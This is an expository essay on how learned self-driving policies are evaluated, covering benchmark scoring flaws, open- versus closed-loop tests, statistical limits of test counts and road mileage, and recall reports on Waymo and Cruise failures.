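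CARLA's score has a different weakness, which is that a car likely to make mistakes can score higher by stopping early. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each violation. If a violation reduces the factor by 30%, a car that stops after completing 60% of its route without a violation scores 60, but one that continues to 80% and commits a violation on the way scores 56.

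Sisask and colleagues' results contain a case like this. On one set of routes, their Transformer policy completed 80% of the distance and their simpler policy completed 52%. The Transformer policy also hit vehicles and left the road less often, but it ran more red lights and scored 17 against the simpler policy's 27. This is a flaw in the measure. Neither policy trained on the score, so neither learned to exploit the flaw, but a policy trained on it could.

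Benchmark scores can also influence the choice of training data. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, the developers of SimScale select simulated paths that do well on EPDMS, the rule-based score of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark. DrivoR, a planner trained with SimScale's data, had the best EPDMS in the comparison, 54.7. Because the same rules helped to choose the training data and judge the result, the score is weak evidence that DrivoR would drive better than a planner trained by self-play. It also doesn't show that DrivoR exploited the score, since paths that follow sensible rules may be good examples to learn from.

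### What demonstrations still contribute

GIGAFLOW shows that a car can learn to avoid collisions without demonstrations, but human driving also follows conventions that a collision penalty doesn't capture. Sisask and colleagues put two cars on course to meet where a side road with a yield line joins a main road. The cars never collided in 63 tests, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. Hiding the yield line from the policy changed the outcome only once. Two copies of a policy can settle who goes first in any way that works for both, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

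The policy treated pedestrians similarly. When someone was waiting at a crosswalk, it stopped in 39% of tests. When someone was already crossing, it stopped in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. In most of these cases it touched nobody and so lost no reward, although a pedestrian might reasonably feel threatened.

Developers could write a penalty for each convention they notice. Sisask and colleagues suggest one for driving past waiting pedestrians, but they have not found a general rule for whether a car yielded properly. People yield constantly without crashing, so demonstrations contain many examples of it. This makes demonstrations most useful where rules are hard to write. Written penalties help most in situations that people avoid.

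GIGAFLOW's policy had similar results on Waymo's benchmark for realistic simulated traffic, which compares simulated driving with recorded human behavior. It scored 0.62, better than several models trained on human data, but below the 0.66 of the best such model in the comparison and the 0.72 achieved by replaying human behavior. GIGAFLOW did well on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but scored only 0.26 for realistic speeds, compared with 0.43 for the best model. Unrealistic speeds matter on real roads because other drivers judge when to pull out partly by how fast they expect an approaching car to be going.

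*SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies which only maximize rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for human-like behavior during self-play, based on a model trained on human driving. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, also add human data to self-play, but only a small amount. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that a related method, adding an imitation loss, ties the policy to recorded behavior and limits what it can discover. This objection is strongest for emergencies, where the recordings offer little to copy, and weaker for tasks like yielding at an intersection, where the goal is to stay close to recorded behavior.

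Demonstrations can also help developers choose a reward's weights. Because GIGAFLOW's policy accepts different weights without retraining, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting them until the policy drives like an ideal human driver in the recordings. This should work for comfort and lane position, which every recording shows, but it works much less well for the collision penalty because of the value gap.

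## Testing whether the gap has been closed

Crash-free recordings are a poor test of the finished policy too. Open-loop tests on them are easy to run, but developers also need to test the policy in closed loop in dangerous situations.

### Why agreement with recordings misleads

Bansal and colleagues compared two of their five ChauffeurNet models on 10,000 recorded situations. M0, the plain imitation model, predicted positions closer to the human driver's than M4 did, the full model trained with disturbed examples and penalties. In closed-loop tests, M4 drove far better. M4's training gives up some accuracy in ordinary driving to avoid crashes. Ordinary recordings contain no crashes, so the test on recorded situations measures the lost accuracy but not the improvement in avoiding crashes.

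The choice of test situations explains part of the mismatch. On artificially disturbed examples, where the correct output is a path back to the lane, M0 had larger errors than M1, which had been trained on such examples. An open-loop test can therefore detect a recovery gap if it starts from disturbed positions.

A larger comparison on the nuPlan benchmark gave the same result. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested planners on 1,118 15-second situations. All scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop score combines progress, comfort and safety, and usually drops to zero if the car causes a collision with another vehicle.

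| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules, learned corrections) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although it receives only the car's own motion and the center line of its route, with no information about other vehicles. IDM is a formula, more than twenty years old, for following a lane and keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. Lowering its maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 m/s² raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but cut its closed-loop score in reactive traffic from 77 to 54.

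A planner's open-loop score can double without any change in how the car drives. PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's path and uses a network to correct only the positions more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller steers by the first two seconds, so the car drives just as it does with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score rises from 42 to 84. When the network also corrected the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell to 58.

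Dauner and colleagues also concluded that rule-based planners drove better than learned ones. That lead has since disappeared. DriveRL, a learned planner in *DriveZero* (2026), scores 95 with replayed traffic and 94 with reactive traffic on the same situations. However, changes in position error still don't match changes in closed-loop collision rate. Theocharous and colleagues tested their retrained networks on 20 dangerous scenes from streets that were not in the training data. UniAD's position error after three seconds fell from 16.77 to 1.99 meters, but its collision rate barely changed. SparseDrive's error rose from 1.97 to 2.39 meters, while its collision rate nearly halved. A car that brakes where the reference path swerves has a large error even if both responses avoid the crash.

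### Photorealistic collision courses

Those collision rates come from *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), a test modeled on Euro NCAP, the program that rates the safety of new cars in Europe. Software reconstructs 14 recorded street scenes in three dimensions, removes the moving traffic and puts one vehicle on a collision course with the tested car. If the tested car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds.

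The other vehicle stands in the lane, comes head-on or crosses from the side. Braking or steering can prevent a crash with a standing or crossing vehicle, but only steering can prevent a head-on crash. The simulator runs each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed. A run without a collision scores 5, and any other run scores

4 × max(0, 1 − v(impact)/v(reference))

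where v(impact) is the relative speed at which the two vehicles collide and v(reference) is what it would have been if the tested car had done nothing. A car that halves the impact speed scores 2.

In the first tests, UniAD crashed in 88.6% of runs and VAD in 92.5% when the car followed the network's planned path without further correction. Ljungbergh and colleagues then wrote a simple program that uses the same networks' object detections and brakes for anything less than two seconds ahead. It avoided at least 90% of the crashes with stationary vehicles, which shows that in those cases the networks had detected the obstacle but planned a path into it.

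Newer networks crash less often but fail in the same way. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) found that the DiffusionDrive network had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. They retrained only the planning part of two networks, using 50 generated scenes for each. Every scene targeted that network's weaknesses and included a safe escape path.

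| Network | Collision rate before | Collision rate after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 28.0% | 12.2% | 4.01 | 4.64 |
| DiffusionDrive | 37.5% | 19.2% | 3.62 | 4.39 |

The improvement is large and held in all three training runs of each network. But we can't use these figures to rank the method against that of Theocharous and colleagues, who measured a collision rate of 52.7% for the unmodified SparseDrive. The same network's results can evidently depend on the test setup.

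Seyam and colleagues also retrained DiffusionDrive on scenes in which another vehicle passes close by and the recorded driver doesn't react. The model's error in an open-loop test with similar scenes fell from 2.37 to 1.22 meters, the best result in the comparison. But it crashed in 38.8% of runs on NeuroNCAP, no better than before.

NeuroNCAP contains no pedestrians because its software cannot render bodies that change shape. It also contains only dangerous scenes, so a policy is not penalized for braking when there is no hazard. *BADAS-3.0* (2026) tests for this by pairing each dangerous scenario with a matching one that has no hazard. A policy passes only if it avoids the collision in the first and raises no false alarm in the second.

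### Hazards the policy has never met

A policy may avoid every hazard of the kinds it trained on but fail to recognize a new kind. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation, such as a construction site, and the other changes one thing about it, such as the type of obstacle. The changed routes cover 17 new kinds of situation, and developers are not allowed to train on them.

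| Policy | Success, standard routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The average success rate of the seven learned policies fell by 22.8%, or 15 percentage points. The expert's result shows that the routes can be completed, but not that rule-based driving handles surprises better, because Gerstenecker and colleagues gave the expert exact information about the scene and extended its rules to cover these situations.

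The individual failures suggest that the policies had learned to recognize CARLA's usual props and had no general concept of a blocked road. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object, handled a construction site perfectly but failed every time once the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning sign. When a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, blocked the way, the scores of the four strongest policies fell from near-perfect to zero. One of these policies, TransFuser++, has a laser scanner, which measures distance regardless of what is printed on the wall.

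The same four policies performed much better when a familiar response was enough. A combined score fell by only 7.2% for hazards that require slowing or stopping, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian, but by 53.6% in situations that required unfamiliar behavior, such as waiting at a fully blocked road.

Scores have since risen, to 83.4% for AutoAgent0, the system with a run-time filter described earlier. Fail2Drive will remain a test of unfamiliar hazards only as long as developers don't design their systems around its 17 situations.

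### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a policy fails with probability p in each of n independent tests. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a perfect result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a driving policy passes all 20 of its tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9%. A policy that fails one time in seven would still pass all 20 almost 5% of the time. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, which gives 15% for 20 tests. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 tests without a failure.

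M4 responded correctly in all 20 of Bansal and colleagues' stop-sign scenarios. This is good evidence that the network uses the sign, but a policy that ran one stop sign in ten would have a 12% chance of the same result. M4 also collided in two of the 20 parked-car tests, so its true collision rate in such tests could be as high as 28% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit).

Even these limits are too favorable if the tests resemble one another. The 20 parked-car variations cover only four locations. Theocharous and colleagues ran each network 2,000 times on NeuroNCAP, but they used only 20 scenarios, with 100 runs of each. The runs measure precisely how a network handles those 20 scenarios, but give much less information about how it would handle a different street.

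A single run of each situation isn't enough either. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) reports that five runs of one CARLA test with the same settings produced two different scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical up to a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged.

The same reasoning applies to miles on the road, as Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND argued in 2016. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, a fleet has to drive about

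3 / (crashes per mile)

without a crash to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the chosen one. The table applies this to the human crash rates given earlier. The last column assumes 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 20 miles per hour.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Crash-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported, Waymo's cities | about 4 | 0.75 million | 16 days |
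| Serious injury or worse, Waymo's cities | 0.22 | 14 million | 9 months |
| Fatal, whole US | 0.011 | 273 million | 16 years |

A fleet that has one fatal crash needs about 430 million miles to show that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the human one. Showing a rate ten times lower takes ten times the distance. The 50 million driverless miles in the IIHS comparison are more than enough for police-reportable crashes but less than a fifth of the distance needed for fatal crashes. Huawei's test car drove 200 kilometers without a takeover, which is still consistent with a rate as high as one takeover every 67 kilometers.

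These distances apply to a policy that doesn't change. Developers retrain their policies often, and old miles count for the new version only if it is no more dangerous than the old one, which the test was supposed to establish. Simulation can supply miles quickly, but only for the hazards and kinds of crash its programmers included.

### When training and testing share a definition

A test cannot reveal an omission that it shares with the training penalties. ChauffeurNet's collision loss, for example, covers only other road users. If the test also counted only overlaps with vehicles, cyclists or pedestrians as crashes, a policy that drove into concrete blocks on the road would get a perfect result in both training and testing, however many miles it drove.

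Published planners come close to this arrangement. PDM-Closed generates 15 candidate paths and selects one with a scoring function that, as Dauner and colleagues acknowledge, closely resembles nuPlan's own metrics. The planner's nuPlan score of 93 shows that it is good at finding paths that score highly on those metrics. The metrics don't penalize running red lights, so the score is no evidence that the car stops at them.

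Rules about fault can also create a blind spot. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes how the NAVSIM benchmark counts collisions. The car is at fault if it hits something with its front, hits a stopped object, or collides sideways while straddling lanes or off the drivable area. If it brakes for no reason and another car hits it from behind, it is not penalized for the collision. A planner trained on the same rule gets no collision penalty for such braking, and the benchmark's collision score won't reveal it.

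A score can also include the right events but weight them badly. Bulat and colleagues tested seven driving systems on a simulated road blocked by two parked cars. CARLA's score rewards route completion, so a system can score higher by pushing through the cars than by stopping. SimLingo never stopped and averaged 52.2, while the three systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. BridgeDrive also never stopped, and once pushed a parked car 55 meters, but it averaged only 36.1, so pushing through doesn't always lead to a higher score.

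Their alternative, decision accuracy, starts by measuring whether the car should go. It then averages how often the car passes without contact when there is room and how often it stops when there isn't. A car that always stops scores 0.5. In tests with the parked cars and with left turns across oncoming traffic, the rule-based expert scored 0.74, a learned policy named TFv6 scored 0.60, and BridgeDrive scored 0.26. On CARLA's own score, TFv6 and BridgeDrive were only four points apart.

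### A check for each kind of omission

If the penalties leave out a type of hazard, developers need to test with hazards that were not used in training, preferably chosen by people who did not write the penalties. They also need to confirm independently that each situation is solvable. Fail2Drive relies on its expert for this, but the expert can fail in situations that are solvable. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine partly in the lane and always left enough room to pass. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, and so did TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from the expert's demonstrations. A developer who trusted the expert would have concluded that the road was blocked. Measuring the free width avoids this error.

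To find bad behavior that nobody thought to write a rule about, people have to watch a random sample of drives, including those with high scores. In another test, three policies squeezed between a vending machine and street barriers 42 times without contact. Fifteen of these passes cleared a barrier by less than 13 centimeters but still scored between 86 and 97. A reviewer would probably object to such a pass, but would never see it by examining only failed drives. If one drive in 100 contains a particular fault, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including it at least once.

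If the penalties treat all crashes alike, the test should grade crashes by severity. In NeuroNCAP's head-on scenarios, the simple braking program crashed in every run and UniAD without path correction crashed in 98.4%, so UniAD was slightly better by collision rate. But the braking program slowed the car before impact and got the better score, 1.80 against 0.10. The scoring formula is still crude because it uses only speed. Applied to pedestrians, it would rate hitting a person no worse than hitting a van at the same speed.

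Finally, a policy trained among replayed traffic needs a test among vehicles that react to it, though reactive traffic also relies on assumptions. Dauner and colleagues consider nuPlan's replayed vehicles too aggressive, because they ignore the tested car, and its reactive vehicles too passive, because they never leave the center of their lane. Even the human drivers' recorded paths scored 94 among replayed vehicles and only 80 among reactive ones. The reactive vehicles also follow a version of IDM, which may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). Developers should therefore use several models of how other drivers react, including at least one not used to train the policy.

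## Failures on public roads

A deployed car can run into a danger that its developers overlooked or misjudged. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect files a recall report with NHTSA, and for driverless cars the repair is usually a software update. The reports describe what the cars did and what the company changed, but they contain little about how the software works. Waymo's reports on a utility pole and a towed truck both list the cause of the defect as "not reported". Companies also rarely disclose which parts of a system learned from data and which engineers wrote.

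Recall reports describe failures, so a well-chosen penalty that prevents crashes never appears in them. The cases below can therefore show how a car's knowledge of danger goes wrong, but not how often, or whether written knowledge fails more often than learned knowledge.

### A utility pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was driving through an alley to pick up a passenger. Wooden poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road rather than behind a curb. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) reports that the car hit one of them at 8 miles per hour as it pulled over. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody.

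Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

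Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs such an estimate so that it can drive over leaves and plastic bags without braking hard. This is a form of severity scaling based on the object instead of the speed. If a pole gets a score as low as a plastic bag's, the planner may not steer around it, even when the car has located it exactly. The perception system must have detected something at that spot to score it, so the error was in the estimate of how bad a collision would be.

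The recall report doesn't specify whether the score was learned or set by hand. If a network learned it from ordinary driving, the value gap could explain the error, because drivers in the recordings don't hit poles. If engineers assigned a score to each type of object, someone may have entered the wrong number. Or a network may have mistaken the pole for something soft, so that a correct table of hand-set scores returned a low one. Each explanation would need a different repair, and the public record doesn't show which is right.

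Waymo updated the software to improve the car's response to poles and updated the map to add hard road edges next to them. A hard edge keeps the car away from a pole regardless of the pole's damage score, but only where the map includes the edge. A corrected score also works at poles missing from the map.

The error could go unnoticed for a long time because a car in normal traffic plans a path within its lane, where there are no poles. The score mattered only when the car left its usual path to pull over. If Waymo's simulated tests graded collisions with the same scores, they would have missed the error too. The damage was small because the car was moving slowly. At 25 miles per hour, it would have had about ten times as much kinetic energy.

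### A truck towed backwards

Five months earlier, also in Phoenix, a tow truck was towing a pickup truck backwards along a shared center turn lane. The pickup hung at an angle and stuck out partly into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

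Waymo's software may have predicted the towed pickup's movement incorrectly, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The pickup's trailing wheels were turned sharply, which kept it at an angle and to one side of the tow truck's path. Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles by January 12, 2024. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had already reported that its software could similarly misjudge the movement of articulated vehicles (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, 2023).

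A larger collision penalty would not have prevented this error, because a planner applies the penalty to predicted positions. Suppose it predicts that the pickup will swing a meter to the left, back behind the tow truck, and plans to pass with half a meter to spare. The predicted overlap is zero, so the penalty is zero whether developers set it at 10 or at 10 million, and the car hits the pickup if the pickup doesn't swing back.

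The second collision happened because every car in the fleet ran the same software. If one human driver misjudges an odd-looking truck, the next may well get it right, but cars in a fleet repeat the mistake until the truck leaves the road or the company intervenes.

### A pedestrian under the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the lane of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline, measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

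| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The robotaxi predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and it keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | Its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan could lead to a collision, but the software doesn't consider this |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses continuous track of the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
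| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved again. After a collision, the software selected whether the car stayed put or pulled over based on who else was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. The front bumper had hit the pedestrian, but the software classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. This would have been sensible after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash.

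Exponent traced the decision to three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location. Koopman adds that the robotaxi's body largely hid her from its laser scanners. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software didn't recognize them as a person's. The car stopped because it detected wheel slip. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

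Ordinary driving recordings never show what to do when a person is under the car, so developers have to specify the response in advance. Cruise's engineers specified one that suited the collisions they had in mind. But it relied on a single classification of the impact and made too little allowance for that classification being wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much that allowance matters. Suppose blocking a lane for a few minutes does 1 unit of harm and dragging a person does 1,000. If p is the probability that someone is under the car, the expected harm is 1,000p from pulling over and 1 from staying put. The car should therefore pull over only if p is below 0.1%. An estimate that low can hardly be justified when the car has just lost track of a pedestrian and then hit something, whichever side it registers the impact on.

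Waiting for Cruise's remote staff would also have caused little delay. The robotaxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and the staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move.

The robotaxi also made errors before the impact. According to Exponent, it accelerated toward the crosswalk because of a learned prediction that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. She did clear its lane, but traffic then stranded her in the next one, and the software didn't treat this as a warning. Exponent also found that the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision, and the investigation report includes the phrase "insane hypothetical."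 Developers who think of a situation this way are unlikely to write a rule or build a test for it.

The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise states that with the updated software the car would have stayed where it was, but doesn't describe the change. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. By the calculation in the previous section, a fleet would need 30 to 300 million miles of test driving for a 95% chance of encountering at least one such collision. A staged test with a dummy could reveal the problem in an afternoon, but only if someone thought to test that scenario.

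Cruise's recall report describes the danger as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, but Koopman concludes from the investigation that the woman was at least partly on the robotaxi's hood before it ran her over. A test with a dummy lying on the road would therefore not reproduce the whole event.

The investigation also has limits because Cruise paid for it. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. Both investigators excluded safety engineering practices. The timeline is more reliable than the judgments about conduct because much of it comes from data the car recorded. Outsiders might have learned less without the investigation. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, it said the company had failed to disclose the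 dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash.

### Stopped school buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, paused, then turned in front of a stopped bus and drove along its left side while students were getting off on the right (The Independent, *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn’t stop for school bus*, 2025). NHTSA opened a federal investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Most of the known violations by Waymo cars happened in Austin, where cameras on the buses recorded them. In one, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

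Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and describes how a car that had correctly stopped or slowed for a bus could set off again:

1. The software included features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
2. A software release of August 2025 changed how the car predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, the car sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle.
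4. It then drove on to get out of the way, past the flashing lights.

On this account, the car had detected that it should stop, but a different aim took priority. The two aims could already conflict before August, but the old predictions hadn't triggered the conflict. A written rule can thus become dangerous without being changed, because its effect depends on the predictions it receives. Waymo doesn't disclose whether a learned network makes these predictions.

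After the repair, which reached all affected cars by November 17, moving out of the way no longer outranks waiting for the bus. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks would make this kind of ordering explicit. Waymo reported no collisions and argued that the cars could still detect and avoid people while they passed a bus.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled error, all from between September 25 and November 14. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin alone had counted 20 violations by December 1. At least eight of them therefore had another cause, or Waymo hadn't yet traced them to this error. The school district asked the company to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses, and a district spokesperson says Waymo refused.

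An incident on January 12, 2026, after the repair, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

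The car's caution had worked until then, but a car that was right to stop can still be wrong to start again. The question suggests that the car's software had not clearly identified what it detected, so perception contributed to the incident, along with a human error. Once the system had registered the signals as off, the written rule against passing a bus could not prevent the mistake.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. Behavior cloning on recordings of such drivers would teach a car to do the same, and more recordings would not help unless developers removed or relabeled the violations. Nothing in the public record indicates that Waymo's cars learned the behavior this way, so blaming the company's training data would be unfounded.

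*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine by late January. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters every week. If there were 3,000 encounters a week and the violations occurred over about 20 weeks of school, the cars passed a bus illegally about once in 1,900 encounters. The true rate is probably higher, because the 32 incidents come from only two districts while the encounters are nationwide. Even so, a test with a few hundred buses could easily have missed the problem.

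In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had been adequate, in an inquiry that covers 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo had completed the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Because that period includes several months of school as well as the summer vacation, the lack of citations is some evidence of progress. NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). The evidence so far suggests badly ordered priorities in the cases covered by the recall, and uncertain perception and a wrong human answer in the January case.

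### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Two recalls from 2026 involve similar errors. On April 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. As with the pole, the car detected the hazard but underestimated the danger.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. The company had no final software repair when it filed the report, so it restricted driving when and where fast roads had a higher risk of flooding. These restrictions don't require the car to judge the water, but they depend on the company predicting where floods will occur. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

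The other recall concerns freeway construction zones. On April 19, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It doesn't specify which happened in each case.

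Waymo's repair improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave the zones a higher priority and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. The last change lets a car respond to a possible danger before confirming it, which Cruise's post-collision software failed to do.

The problem recurred after the repair when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. California then barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Regulators noted that the incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Construction zones differ in their signs, cones and lane layouts, so a fix for one set of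 incidents may not prevent errors in other zones.

### Crash rates across the fleet

A fleet can have all these failures and still crash less often than people. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In December 2025, the company also told CBS News that it had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

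The IIHS comparison described at the start provides independent support, although its 68% reduction is smaller and covers a broader class of crashes. The comparison includes 64 Waymo crashes. If we treat the human crash rate as exact and the Waymo crashes as independent of each other, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 59% and 75%. This is strong evidence that the fleet has fewer ordinary crashes.

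The figure for serious crashes depends on far fewer events. At Waymo's human benchmark of 0.22 per million miles, people would have 22 such crashes in 100 million miles, and a 95% reduction would leave about one. With one crash in that distance, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction starts at about 75%. Even then, the cars would be much safer than people, but it would take many more miles to establish the second digit of "95%".

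The evidence on fatal crashes is weaker still. The Independent cites NHTSA's figures of 100 million miles driven by July 2025 and about two million more each week. At that pace, the total would have reached about 240 million miles by November 2026, although a growing fleet may have driven more. Even with no fatal crashes, 240 million miles would be less than the 273 million calculated in the previous section.

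These calculations assume that crashes are independent, but the incidents with the towed truck and the construction zones give reason to doubt that. Seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one day. If a similar error caused serious crashes, the fleet's crash rate could rise sharply before the company noticed, and a low average from earlier months would not have predicted the increase.

The comparison also favors a fleet whose owner can choose where and when it drives. Waymo keeps its cars away from roads that may flood and has repeatedly withdrawn them from freeways. Human drivers in the same cities still drive during storms, and their crashes count toward the human rate. A fair comparison would match weather, time of day and type of road, as well as area. Restricting where the cars go is a legitimate way to prevent crashes, but it doesn't show that they can handle the conditions they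 avoid.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous behavior that hurts nobody. None of the school bus violations in the recall involved a collision, so they would not appear in these figures however often they happened.

Even when a crash counts, it can be hard to decide what a human driver would have done. On January 23, 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. An attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, according to the company's own model. At 6 miles per hour, a car has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14.

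This comparison covers only how quickly the car braked once the child appeared. It leaves out how fast the car should have been going with other children and a crossing guard nearby. If the car had started at about 16 miles per hour and braked at the same constant rate over the same distance, it would have stopped just short of the child (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9). This is a rough estimate, but it shows that slowing down slightly beforehand can matter as much as a fast reaction. NHTSA is investigating whether the car's behavior, including its speed, was appropriate for a school zone at drop-off time.

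The agency asked Waymo how its cars recognize school zones and groups of children, and how the software made its decisions. Waymo's answers appear to be redacted in the public copy. Readers cannot infer them from the fleet's crash rate, because it reflects the combined effect of sensors, maps, learned networks, written rules, remote staff and restrictions on where the cars drive.
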